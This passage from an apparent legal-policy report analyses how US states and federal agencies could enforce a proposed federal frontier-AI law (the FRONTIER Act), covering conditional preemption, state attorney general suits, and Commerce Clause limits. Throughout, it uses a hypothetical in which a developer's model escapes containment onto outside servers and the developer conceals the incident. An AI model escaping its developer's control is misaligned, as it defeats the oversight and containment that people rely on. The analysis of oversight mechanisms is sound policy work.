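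Environmental grants are far below the upper figure. Federal money makes up about 27% of the average state environmental budget, according to ECOS's *National Environmental Protection* (2025), and ECOS found that the median agency's budget was $179.2 million in fiscal 2023. The federal share of a budget that size would be about $50 million, well under 1% of total spending in most states. Losing highway money is a larger threat, but in 2015 a federal appeals court rejected Texas's argument that the Clean Air Act's highway penalty was coercive under *NFIB*.

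A grant for AI enforcement would probably be even smaller, because there are so few developers to watch. Courts would have little reason to call such a small grant coercive, but a reluctant state could easily do without it. Congress could instead threaten to withhold a larger grant, as the Trump administration has tried to do with broadband money to discourage state AI laws. A larger threat would carry more risk of being found coercive under *NFIB*, and Congress would also have to explain how funding for roads or health care relates to AI incidents.

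### Who does the work now

According to the Environmental Council of the States (ECOS), as of March 2025 all 50 states ran most of the Clean Air Act's programs, 49 ran the drinking water program, 48 the hazardous waste program and 47 the water permit program. The EPA said in its strategic plan for 2018–2022 that states had taken on more than 96% of the authority that federal environmental law lets them assume. States also carry out more than 90% of enforcement and compliance actions, according to ECOS (2024). ECOS represents state environmental agencies and so has an interest in a high number, but federal data on hazardous waste also suggest that the states' share is high.

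The EPA still does a lot of inspecting. Its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts nearly 8,300 inspections and 2,127 concluded civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most cases in nine years. But *Making America Polluted Again* (Sellers, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) found that the EPA launched fewer civil court cases in 2025 than any administration had in the past 20 years, and that every type of inspection studied declined from 2024. Both accounts can be right, because cases often take years. Many that ended in fiscal 2025 would have started under earlier leadership, so new filings are a better guide to future enforcement.

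The agency also has far fewer people. In July 2025 it announced a cut from 16,155 employees to 12,448, or nearly 23%. The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, was still using those figures in May 2026 in *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges*, and warned that the agency could lose technical knowledge that would be hard to replace.

States cannot easily make up the difference. The EPA gave them about $97.5 million for hazardous waste programs in fiscal 2025, but ECOS says the EPA's main grants for running federal programs have barely changed in 20 years despite inflation. In North Carolina, funding for the state environmental agency has fallen 32% since 2010, according to DeSmog's *Proposed EPA Cuts Further Imperil Environmental Protections in Cash-Strapped States* (2025). The typical state agency's budget grew between fiscal 2020 and 2023, but mainly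 because of temporary federal money for water infrastructure.

### How unevenly states enforce

The EPA expects inspectors to visit every large producer of hazardous waste at least once in five years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026) found that inspectors reached 81% of 6,827 such sites from 2020 through 2024. The inspected sites produced about 94% of the waste.

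Of the 38 states and territories that committed to the full schedule, 15 had every site inspected, while Maine had only 46% inspected. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall but probably not a gap that wide. California, the state that matters most for AI, is missing from the analysis because its inspection records were incomplete.

Federal inspections also seem to lead to tougher consequences. The EPA led 8% of the inspections, but these produced 23% of the formal enforcement actions and 28% of the penalties. Its median penalty was $18,750, compared with $11,999 for the states. The agency may have chosen worse sites to inspect, and the inspector general did not look for causes.

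The drinking water crisis in Jackson, Mississippi, shows how relying on a state for information can delay federal action. Tests had found too much lead in the city's water by 2015. Mississippi, which had run the federal drinking water program since 1977, took no formal action against the city and was slow to tell the EPA about the problems. The EPA learned how bad they were only when it inspected the system in February 2020. The system failed in August 2022. The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that the EPA might have acted sooner if the state had reported promptly and accurately.

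Other audits found similar weaknesses in larger states and in the EPA's own oversight. *EPA, watchdog clash over state air permitting oversight* (Reilly, 2024) describes a 2024 audit which found that air regulators in Texas and California were failing to track potentially significant polluters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the EPA could not show how far it assessed the work of its regional offices, because it did not record the outcomes of its review meetings. In a 2021 audit, many current and former EPA enforcement staff doubted that states had either the capacity or the political will to enforce the law consistently.

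### Moving the model to AI

A conditional preemption law for frontier developers might divide the work as follows.

| Step | Air pollution | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | The EPA limits a pollutant | The Commerce Department sets safety and reporting duties |
| Propose a program | Each state writes a plan | Interested states apply |
| Do the daily work | State staff issue permits and inspect plants | State staff receive incident reports and examine records |
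| Step in | The EPA imposes a federal plan | Federal staff examine developers where a state declines or fails |

This would solve one problem from the escaped-model case. Congress may not be able to make an unwilling state office forward an employee's tip. But it could make forwarding a condition of running the program, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FERC v. Mississippi* that Congress may set requirements for states that keep regulating a field Congress could have taken over. California could refuse the condition by giving up the program. As Jackson shows, though, a state can accept a duty to report and still fail to report.

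The small number of frontier AI developers is a bigger difficulty. Around 2020, the EPA and the states oversaw about 1.2 million regulated entities, according to GAO, and no federal agency could visit that many factories, farms and water systems without help. Most of the leading American frontier developers have their headquarters in California. Most other states would have no developer to inspect, so they would have no reason to apply to run a federal AI program.

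If California accepted, it would in effect become the enforcer for the whole country. It would pay for staff to prevent harms that would mostly fall on people elsewhere, while collecting taxes from the companies it was policing. Congress worried about a similar conflict in the strip-mining law, where it found that competition between coal-producing states could weaken their standards. Unlike a coal company, which has to dig where the coal is, an AI developer could keep its engineers in San Francisco, train its model in Texas and threaten to move either operation.

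State inspectors would also need skills that few states have. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) compare overseeing AI models to approving drugs and regulating nuclear safety, work they think most state agencies cannot do. They think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development and extreme risks, especially those related to national security. A large state could hire specialists, but it makes little sense for several states to compete for the same few people to examine the same few companies.

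Vehicle pollution is probably a better comparison for training models. In 1967 Congress overrode most state standards for new vehicles, rather than asking each state to write a plan for engine design. Only California could seek permission to keep its own standards, and the EPA now deals directly with manufacturers. A central agency suits this work because a few investigators with the right skills can accomplish a lot when a handful of companies make products for the whole country. Of the more than $652 million in civil penalties that the EPA assessed in fiscal 2025, about $600 million came from three settlements over illegally imported vehicles and engines.

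The case for using states to enforce AI rules is much stronger for the hospitals, schools and employers that use AI systems. There are many thousands of these organizations, and state agencies already oversee most of them. State health departments inspect hospitals for Medicare under agreements with the federal government, and about 20 states run federally approved workplace safety programs. State health inspectors would need training to check whether a hospital was monitoring a diagnostic tool for errors, but they already know how hospitals work. A federal agency could test a widely sold tool once, and state inspectors could check how people used it.

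*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung 2026) proposes conditional preemption for AI, modeled on the Clean Air Act's state plans. The comparison works well for uses of AI such as hiring and facial recognition, which make up most of Hung's examples. States' constitutional argument for keeping a role is weaker than their policy argument. Hung suggests that barring states from regulating AI would raise some of the same concerns as commandeering them, but under *Hodel*, Congress can prohibit all state regulation of an activity within its commerce power, provided that the law regulates private actors, as *Murphy* requires.

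Neither use of the model works well unless the federal government can step in. The EPA runs the hazardous waste program itself in Iowa, Alaska, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. From 2020 through 2024, it inspected every large producer in each place except Alaska, where it inspected 83%. But it could hardly do the same if 20 states gave up their programs at once, especially after losing nearly a quarter of its staff. States know this, so a threat to take over their programs is less convincing.

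Congress should not assume that states will fill a gap the federal government leaves either. When the Supreme Court narrowed the reach of the Clean Water Act in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), nearly half the states had no program to regulate dredging and filling and would not have one for years, according to *Shifting Waters of Cooperative Federalism*, from the Environmental Law Institute (ELI). Some people nonetheless expected state programs to protect the waters that had lost federal coverage.

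The federal government would start with much less enforcement capacity for AI than it has for environmental law. CAISI tests models but does not inspect developers, and a statute that made it the fallback without giving it more staff would be constitutional but nearly useless. If California declined to run the program, no one would enforce the rules against a developer there that stayed silent. Congress could fix this by funding enough federal examiners to take over from California, but because most developers are there, those examiners could handle nearly all enforcement nationwide without the states.

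## State attorneys general who choose to enforce federal law

Congress can give state attorneys general the right to sue companies that break a federal law and let each one decide whether to sue. This requires much less of a state than running a federal program, because the state doesn't have to hire inspectors and loses no federal money if it never files a case.

The rule against commandeering bars federal orders to state officials, so it does not prevent Congress from giving state attorneys general a right to sue. If the Brady Act had merely allowed sheriffs to run background checks, Sheriff Jay Printz could have declined to run them and would have had nothing to challenge. State law still determines what an attorney general may do, so a legislature that disliked federal AI policy could forbid its own attorney general to enforce it.

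Congress has put rights of this kind into more than 20 statutes on specific subjects since 1976, according to *State Enforcement as a Federal Legislative Tool* (Chopra and Frotman, 2025).

### Children's data and medical records

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) restricts what websites and apps may collect from children under 13. Parents cannot sue under it, but a state attorney general can if a violation threatens the state's residents. The attorney general can seek an injunction or compensation for those residents. Before suing, the state normally has to notify the Federal Trade Commission, which may join the case. While a commission lawsuit against a company is pending, states cannot sue that company over the same violation.

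States were slow to use this power. Texas appears to have filed the first state cases in 2007, seven years after the federal rules took effect. Later cases have been larger. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million over data that YouTube had collected from children, and $34 million of that went to New York, which had brought the case with the commission. Thirty-three states jointly sued Meta in 2023, partly under COPPA.

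The HITECH Act of 2009 lets state attorneys general enforce the federal privacy rules for medical records on similar terms. Connecticut brought the first case in 2010, against the insurer Health Net, which had lost a hard drive with the records of about 446,000 residents. Like the California developer, the company knew about the incident and kept quiet, in its case for some six months. It settled for $250,000. The law caps what a state can win at $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement, so this part of a state's case poses little financial risk to a large company.

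### Consumer finance

Section 1042 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives states more freedom. The act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and banned unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance. Section 1042 lets state attorneys general enforce that ban against most companies in federal or state court. They have to notify the bureau first, but they do not have to stop if the bureau sues too. In 2020 a federal appeals court let Pennsylvania pursue the student loan company Navient even though the bureau had sued it first.

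Chopra and Frotman count about 50 state actions under section 1042, compared with about 350 actions by the bureau itself. The bureau joined 15 of the state cases. All 50 states took part in two of them, and 23 states, led by officials of both parties, took part in at least one other. Chopra, who was the bureau's director, and Frotman, its general counsel, wanted states to do more, but by their own count states have made fairly modest use of the section. They suggest that attorneys general often prefer to bring state-law claims in state courts, which they know better and where they may expect more deference. The FRONTIER Act would remove much of that alternative by preempting state reporting duties, so states might use a federal right to sue over AI more often.

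The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reading of section 1042 has changed with the administration. The section lets states enforce "this title," meaning the consumer finance part of Dodd-Frank. That title also makes it illegal for finance companies to break 18 other consumer laws. In 2022 the bureau concluded that states could therefore enforce all 18, and a federal judge in Pennsylvania agreed in 2024. The bureau's new leaders withdrew the interpretation in May 2025. Smith and Bartholomew (2025), in *Even As States Step Up, They Can't Fully Fill CFPB's Shoes*, prefer the narrower reading because they doubt that Congress would grant so much power in two words. Courts will decide which reading is right, but the dispute lets companies litigate that question before a court considers the facts of a case.

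States became more active as the second Trump administration shrank the bureau. In April 2025 the bureau's leaders told staff to shift resources away from enforcement that states could do. The next month New York sued Capital One in what Smith and Bartholomew call a "carbon copy" of a case the bureau had dropped. By July 2026, 46 states had reached a $45 million settlement with Block, the owner of Cash App, over claims that it had misled users about the app's safety. That month States Newsroom's *State AGs expand consumer work as prices rise* (2026) reported that attorneys general of both parties had hired former bureau employees. But Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said of consumer complaints, "You probably don't get to it as fast as you want."

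Many of these newer cases rely on state law, so they show states' willingness to act more than the value of section 1042. Attorneys general also sued in December 2025 over an attempt to defund the bureau, and a federal court ruled in September 2026 that it must stay funded, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attorneys general are unlikely to have put staff time into that case if they thought they could replace the bureau.

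### Opting in under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is closer to COPPA than to section 1042. Under the July House text, a state attorney general must opt in before suing. Those who opt in also receive copies of the incident reports that reach the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, apparently including reports from the public. This could matter a lot in the California case, because the attorney general might act on an employee's tip that the Under Secretary had chosen not to review.

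States may find it hard to opt in, because they would do so under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue, with no deadline. Several other regulations in the bill are due within 180 days. If the Under Secretary never issued the opt-in regulations, California could argue that the statute itself gives it the right to opt in, and the developer would reply that no valid way of opting in existed. A court would have little basis for ordering an official to write an optional regulation, so a hostile or slow Under Secretary could leave the states' right to sue in doubt. Congress could avoid this by letting attorneys general opt in with a letter.

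States would also get less information than federal officials about the largest developers. An attorney general who opted in would get redacted copies of the reports by a developer's independent verification organization, while the Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General could demand the full versions. A state that thought a redaction went too far could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The verification organization could also refer violations of the bill's verification rules directly to states that had opted in.

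### Suing over the missing report

Suppose Congress has passed the July text and California's attorney general has opted in. The developer learns of the escape on March 1, so its report is due by March 4. It files nothing, and in June the attorney general receives a tip from an employee.

The bill gives state officials no power to demand a company's records before they sue. California could try to use its investigative powers under state law. It could also sue based on the tip and get the logs through discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. Suing this way would work only if the tip is detailed enough to keep a judge from dismissing the case at the start.

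Before filing, the attorney general has to send written notice and a copy of the complaint to the U.S. Attorney General and the Under Secretary. If that is not feasible, the notice can go out when the state files. There is no waiting period in which the developer could file its overdue report and defeat the suit, as the company in *Steel Co.* did, so California could give notice and sue on the same day. California could also plausibly show its own injury, because a state that has opted in is supposed to get a copy of the report.

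The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. On June 12, 100 days after the deadline, California could ask for up to $100 million. A judge could award far less, and the bill does not specify whether the money would go to the state or to the U.S. Treasury.

California could also ask for an injunction ordering the developer to file the report. If the developer were large enough to need a safety framework, the judge could order it to follow the containment procedures in that framework. But the state could not use the bill's emergency power to suspend the model, because only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order and only the U.S. Attorney General could sue to enforce it.

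The attorney general of another state, such as Texas or Vermont, could also opt in and sue the same company, but might have to sue in California if the escape had no connection to their own state. The bill has no rule for coordinating several state suits over one missing report.

### When the federal government steps in

California's case would then depend heavily on what the U.S. Attorney General did.

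| Federal action | Effect on California's case |
|---|---|
| None | It goes ahead |
| Joins California's case | It goes ahead, and federal lawyers can argue and appeal |
| Sues first over the missing report | California cannot sue over the report while the federal case is pending |
| Sues after California does | The court pauses California's claim over the report |
| Has its suit dismissed without a binding resolution on the merits | California can resume |
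| Settles with the developer | Unclear; the developer would argue that California's claim is over |

The third row reflects what the drafters probably meant. As written, the bar applies when the U.S. Attorney General sues under a subparagraph that authorizes only state suits. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, because the matching provision for verification organizations has the right cross-reference, but the sponsors should fix it.

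The bill works well for the state if the federal government does nothing. Federal officials cannot veto California's suit, and if they join it, they get a say but not control. A weak federal suit is more dangerous to the state's case than federal inaction. The Justice Department could file a short complaint over the missing report the day after California sued, and the court would have to pause the state's claim. The bill sets no deadline for the federal case to make progress and gives California no right to take part in it. After two years the department might settle for $1 million, although the maximum penalty had already reached $100 million by the day California sued. California could argue that a settlement does not resolve the merits, because no judge has decided them. The developer would answer that the federal government had settled a federal claim on everyone's behalf.

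The sponsors have not drawn attention to this. Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the states' power to sue in its summary of the bill but did not mention the pause.

A recent antitrust case suggests what states could lose. The federal government and a large group of states took Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, to trial as a monopoly. In the first days of the trial, the Trump administration and six Republican-led states accepted a $280 million settlement. According to the States Newsroom article, 33 states and Washington, D.C., continued the case and won a jury verdict in April 2026. Antitrust law gives states their own right to sue without waiting for the federal government. If the FRONTIER Act's rules had applied, the court would have paused the states' overlapping claims long before the trial.

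There are decent reasons to put the federal case first. Otherwise, two governments could seek separate penalties for the same failure to disclose, or ask judges for conflicting orders about the same model. The evidence might also include security details that federal officials want to keep from spreading. Federal priority partly addresses Scalia's concern in *Printz* about the president's control over enforcement. The arrangement is also common. The *Safer GAMING Act* (2025), another House bill, would likewise bar state suits while a federal one is pending.

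None of these reasons requires an open-ended pause. Congress could end the pause if the federal case made no progress for six months, or let the state join that case and object to a settlement. Section 1042 has operated without any pause, and the Navient case shows that courts can manage two suits at once.

### Whether more enforcers would help

States are most useful as a backup when the federal government doesn't act. The Justice Department might go easy on a developer whose models the military uses, or have other priorities, and an elected attorney general from another party could still bring the case. In *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016), Danielle Citron found that states had enforced privacy rules nimbly and were less constrained by politics than federal agencies. She relied partly on interviews with attorneys general and their staff, who would probably view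 their own work favorably, but the Live Nation verdict also supports her finding.

Critics worry that 50 attorneys general would interpret one law differently, for instance by disagreeing about what counts as a loss of control. Companies already complain about this in consumer law. The problem should be smaller here, because everyone would enforce the same federal text and federal courts in California would probably hear most of the suits. A few appeals could settle the main questions, and the U.S. Attorney General could join any case to argue for a uniform reading.

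Political suits are a more serious risk. Many attorneys general later run for governor, and a case against a famous AI company brings publicity. The bill would not stop an attorney general from suing a developer because of the developer's politics. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) found that attorneys general worked across party lines on AI, while their suits against the federal government tended to be partisan. The reporting duty is also hard to abuse, since a developer that filed on time has a simple defense. A claim that a developer failed to follow its own safety framework would be much easier to abuse.

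Many states hire private law firms for large cases, sometimes for a share of the winnings. A penalty of $1 million a day would attract such firms, and they might push for a large payment when better containment would do more good. They would also see sensitive material about how the developer secures its models. In a 2008 product safety law, Congress restricted how private lawyers working for a state could use confidential information from the case in other lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit but probably should, given what the logs of an escaped model might contain.

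Few attorneys general employ anyone who could read those logs. That may matter less in a case about a missing report. California would have to prove that a model escaped, that the company knew and that it filed no report, and an engineer's testimony and a few internal messages might be enough. Judging whether the containment was adequate is much harder. States could pool money to hire experts, as they do in other big cases, but those experts would start work only after someone told a state that something was wrong.

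## How far Congress can regulate AI development under the Commerce Clause

A state attorney general or federal agency can enforce a federal AI law only if Congress had the power to pass it. For most AI rules, that power would come from the Commerce Clause, which easily covers a company that sells a frontier model nationwide. It is less clear whether the clause covers models that nobody sells or people who are not in business.

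### What the commerce power covers

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court sorted the activities Congress may regulate into three categories. The first is the use of the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways and phone lines. The second is the instrumentalities of commerce, such as aircraft and trucks, along with people and goods traveling in interstate commerce. Congress can protect these even from a local threat, such as theft from a parked shipment. The third and broadest category is activity that substantially affects interstate commerce, even if it happens within a single state.

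Most of the disputes are about substantial effects. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, sowed 23 acres of wheat when his federal allotment was 11.1. Filburn said the extra wheat was for use on the farm. The Court upheld a penalty anyway, because a farmer who grows wheat for the farm doesn't have to buy it. One farm's effect on the national price was trivial, but Congress could consider the combined effect of many such farms.

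*Lopez* was the first case in decades in which the Court found that a law went beyond the commerce power. A high school senior in San Antonio had brought a handgun to school, which was a federal crime. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violence, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened students learn less and become less productive workers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered that this reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything, including marriage and child custody. The Court struck down the law 5–4 because carrying a gun in a school zone is not an economic activity and the law did not require prosecutors to show a link to interstate commerce in each case.

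Five years later, in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court. Congress had made findings about the economic cost of this violence, but the Court held that the violence itself was not economic activity.

The power looked broad again in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Federal agents had destroyed six marijuana plants that a California patient, Diane Monson, was growing legally under state law. The Court ruled 6–3 for the government, asking only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that homegrown marijuana, taken as a whole, would affect the national market. It refused to make an exception to a comprehensive drug law. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result for a different reason. He argued that Congress may regulate even "noneconomic local activity" when this is necessary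 to a broader regulation of interstate commerce, according to the excerpts in Princeton University's *Gonzales v. Raich*.

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which also limited coercive grants to states, restricted Congress's power to require purchases under the Commerce Clause. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty, and five justices concluded that the commerce power did not support this requirement. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the framers gave Congress the power "to regulate commerce, not to compel it" (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2012). The requirement survived because a different majority upheld it as a tax (SCOTUSblog, *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, 2012).

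### A model sold nationwide

A developer that sells access to its model over the internet has customers in every state. Congress can regulate the safety of that product for the same reason it can regulate the safety of cars and drugs.

The developer's lawyers might object that most safety duties apply to training, which happens before any sale. This argument would have been strong in 1895, when the Court held that manufacturing was not commerce and refused to apply the antitrust laws to a combination that controlled about 98% of the country's sugar refining. The Court abandoned the distinction between manufacturing and commerce in the late 1930s and early 1940s.

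A better objection, from *Lopez*, is that AI safety laws aim to prevent events such as a biological attack, and the government cannot justify a law merely by pointing to the economic cost of crime. But the Court looks at the activity that Congress regulates, so the harm need not be economic. Unlike the student in *Lopez*, an AI developer is making a commercial product. In *Raich*, the Court listed the federal bans on biological weapons and nuclear material as examples of a common way to regulate commerce in a product.

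### A model used only inside the company

Regulating the escaped model in the California case is harder to justify, because the developer never sold it. The government still has a good argument under *Wickard*. A developer that uses its own model to write code doesn't need to buy that work from someone else, just as Filburn didn't need to buy wheat. Congress could also reasonably worry that exempting internal models would undermine the rest of the law, since developers could keep their riskiest models in-house and use them to build the products they sell.

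The developer could reply that *Wickard* and *Raich* were about the supply of a commodity. Congress limited Filburn's wheat to keep prices up, whereas a rule about containing models has nothing to do with the price of AI services. The government would then have to argue that poor containment leads to an escape, which causes damage and, in turn, economic loss. That looks like the chain of inferences the Court rejected in *Lopez*.

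This reply would probably fail for a commercial developer, whose internal models help it make products to sell. It would be more persuasive from a research institute that sells nothing and keeps its model on a closed network. If a model escapes onto the internet, the government has a simpler argument. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the internet is both a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce, so Congress could require a report of the escape without proving any effect on a market.

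### Free weights from a nonprofit or hobbyist

A developer that gives its model away can still fall under Congress's commerce power. The Supreme Court said in a 1997 case about a nonprofit summer camp in Maine that nonprofits can take part in interstate commerce. People in every state can download a model's weights from a public website, and some of them will use the free model instead of paying for another. Congress could therefore regulate the developer either because it distributes the model over the internet, a channel of interstate commerce, or because the free model affects the interstate market for paid ones.

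A hobbyist could answer that giving away a model file is no more an economic activity than carrying a gun. If the hobbyist posts the file online, that argument would probably fail, because Congress can regulate what people send through the channels of commerce whether or not they charge for it. (Publishing weights may be protected speech, but that objection would apply to any power Congress used.) The hobbyist has a much better case if the model stays on a home computer, particularly if the law is a short, stand-alone ban like the one in *Lopez*.

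The FRONTIER Act might cover some hobbyists, even though none could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a model's total includes the operations used in both "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model. Someone who spent a weekend adapting a very large open model could arguably have "trained" a frontier model and owe the government incident reports. A court might avoid this result by counting only the hobbyist's own computing, or by finding that the hobbyist was not an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce." The sponsors could prevent the problem by exempting small modifications.

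### Reports from data center owners

The FRONTIER Act puts no duties on data center owners as such, but another law could require them to report very large training runs or signs that a model is running without permission. In the California case, an owner might notice an escaped model using its machines when the developer had told nobody about the escape.

Most large data centers import chips and rent computing power to customers in other states, so their business is plainly interstate. An owner's best objection is that a data center is a building and land use is traditionally a state matter, but a reporting duty does not determine where anyone can build. In 2001 the Court relied partly on the states' traditional role in land use when it interpreted the Clean Water Act as not covering ponds at an abandoned gravel pit in Illinois. However, the strip-mining law in *Hodel* intruded much further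 on land use than a reporting duty would, and the Court upheld it unanimously.

A reporting duty can face a constitutional challenge if it applies to companies that may not be doing any business. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required millions of companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned them. A federal judge in Alabama ruled in 2024 that this exceeded Congress's powers, partly because the duty applied to companies simply for being incorporated. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2025. Congress could avoid most of this dispute by limiting an AI reporting duty to owners who rent out computing power or operate above a certain size.

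### An order to hire an auditor

A developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act's outside audits are a forced purchase, citing *NFIB*. It could also argue that the law rests on predictions about what AI might do, and quote Roberts's statement that Congress may not dictate conduct today "because of prophesied future activity."

Roberts, however, was writing about people who had not entered the insurance market. A frontier developer is already training models, and Congress can set conditions on how it does so. Since the 1930s, federal securities law has required companies that sell shares to the public to hire independent accountants, and nothing in *NFIB* suggests that this is unconstitutional.

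The bill's wording leaves the audit duty open to one objection. A company that closed its AI program last year could still count as a large developer, because the revenue and spending tests cover the previous three years. It could argue that Congress was making it buy a service for a business it had left. The bill avoids this problem in its registration clause, under which a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement and paying a fee. Congress could write the audit duty the same way.

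The taxing power that saved the insurance requirement would be a poor substitute for the commerce power. The Court treated the insurance penalty as a tax partly because it was modest and the Internal Revenue Service collected it. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, which government lawyers would have to sue to collect, look much more like a punishment.

### How drafters secure the link to commerce

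Since *Lopez*, drafters have usually included a jurisdictional element, a phrase that limits a law to people or things connected to interstate commerce. The FRONTIER Act has several of these elements.

| Term in the bill | Required link to interstate or foreign commerce | Who might dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | The entity is "operating in" it | A hobbyist or a small local lab |
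| Foundation model | Someone has made the model available or used it there | A developer whose model is still in testing |
| AI-related development expenditures | The developer paid or incurred the amounts there | A company just above a spending threshold |

The first link is easy to prove for any sizable lab, even one with no customers. Days after *Lopez*, the Court held in *United States v. Robertson* (1995) that an Alaskan gold mine was engaged in interstate commerce. The mine's owner had bought equipment in California, hired workers from out of state and taken some of the gold out of Alaska. A California lab that buys chips made in Taiwan and rents servers in Texas is at least as connected to interstate commerce.

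The definition of a foundation model is riskier. The Court has said that "affecting commerce" shows Congress meant to use its full power, and that "in commerce" covers less. The bill has only the narrower wording. This slightly helps the California developer argue that its internal model isn't covered, especially if the model escaped during testing, before the company had used it for any work. A court would probably still reject the argument, because the bill expressly regulates development.

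In 2007, a federal appeals court applying a statute with similar wording overturned a conviction for receiving child sexual abuse images online because the government had not proved that the images crossed a state line. Congress broadened the statute the next year. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could prevent the same problem by adding "or affecting" before "interstate or foreign commerce."

The interstate commerce link in the spending definition may do more harm than good. Only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce" count toward the spending thresholds for the upper tiers. A company slightly over a threshold could argue that salaries it pays in California to engineers who live there are not interstate spending. If a court agreed, the company might escape the yearly audit. The sponsors could safely delete the phrase, because the definition of a developer already supplies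 the constitutional link.

The bill also has no findings about how AI development affects commerce. Congress does not need them, but the *Raich* majority called findings helpful when the connection is not obvious. In the drug law at issue there, Congress found that officials could not tell local drugs from interstate ones. In an AI law, Congress could similarly find that developers use internal models to build commercial ones, and that stolen weights can cross state lines in minutes.

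### Other federal powers

Congress could base some AI rules on other powers, though none of these would support a complete safety law as comfortably.

Congress's power over foreign commerce is at least as broad as its power over commerce among the states, and it supports export controls. The Commerce Department used those controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Export controls can restrict who gets a model or its weights, including foreign citizens inside the United States. They are less suited to purely domestic rules, such as requiring a California company to tell the government that a model has escaped onto servers in Nevada.

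Congress's powers to raise armies and provide for defense could support rules on models with military uses. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report on training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Courts give Congress broad but not unlimited room on defense. When the Supreme Court upheld rent control under the war power in 1948, it warned that using that power to address every aftereffect of war could remove the limits on federal power.

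The government can also put safety terms in its contracts without relying on the commerce power. It could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to report incidents and admit inspectors. But a developer that does not want federal business can ignore those terms, and the usual penalty for breaking them is losing the contract or paying damages.

The FRONTIER Act would restrict how officials use these alternatives. Its emergency-order section would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a developer's work on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as preventing espionage. But a developer might challenge an export order, or even a contract term, by arguing that its real purpose was to prevent a catastrophe.

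### Where the commerce power might run out

Some commentators consider federal authority over AI obvious. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* says the Commerce Clause clearly lets Congress suspend state AI laws. The 2026 National AI Framework, a federal policy document, calls AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon," according to MBHB's *Constitutional Collision*. That description fits the leading companies, but not every research group or person that trains a model.

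Kevin Frazier, who writes about AI law, argued in testimony for the House Judiciary Committee that threats to national security and economic stability make frontier models a federal matter. Under *Lopez*, high stakes give Congress a good reason to use a power it has but do not create one, since nobody in that case doubted that guns in schools were dangerous. Frazier's *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more careful. It proposes new limits on state laws that obstruct the national market, going beyond the dormant Commerce Clause, but says these limits would give Congress no additional power. If the Constitution barred a state's rule and Congress had no power to replace it, there would be no rule.

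That gap is unlikely under current law, because a state can usually regulate an activity that is too local for Congress to regulate, such as a hobbyist running a model at home.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Hung thinks the ban strained constitutional limits on Congress because it would have displaced state laws whether or not they conflicted with a federal rule. But the commerce power probably does allow Congress to leave a market mostly unregulated. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also barred states from regulating fares and routes.

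A more serious challenge would arise if the Supreme Court narrowed *Raich* and *Wickard*. None of the six justices who sided with the government in *Raich* is still on the Court. Justice Clarence Thomas warned in dissent that if Congress could regulate Monson's plants, it could regulate "virtually anything," and wrote in 2021 that the federal government's tolerance of state marijuana markets had undermined the decision. Narrowing the two cases would most benefit noncommercial labs and hobbyists. Companies that sell models across state lines would gain little, because interstate sales are commerce even on a narrow reading.

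In marginal cases, courts may also narrow a law without striking it down. In *United States v. Bass* (1971), which *Lopez* discusses, the Court threw out a felon's conviction for possessing a gun because prosecutors had not shown a link to interstate commerce. It read the statute to require that link and so avoided deciding whether Congress could ban possession alone. A hobbyist could win the same way while the law stayed in force for everyone else. The California developer would find this much harder, and if it withheld its report while it litigated, the daily penalties would accumulate.

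## Federal agencies: their powers over AI companies and their staff

Even if Congress has the power to pass an AI safety law, some agency has to enforce it. Federal agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, and as of December 2026, no statute makes any agency responsible for supervising frontier developers. CAISI probably understands frontier models better than any other civilian agency, but it has no power over the companies that build them. Other agencies do have such powers, but Congress granted them for other purposes.

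### CAISI

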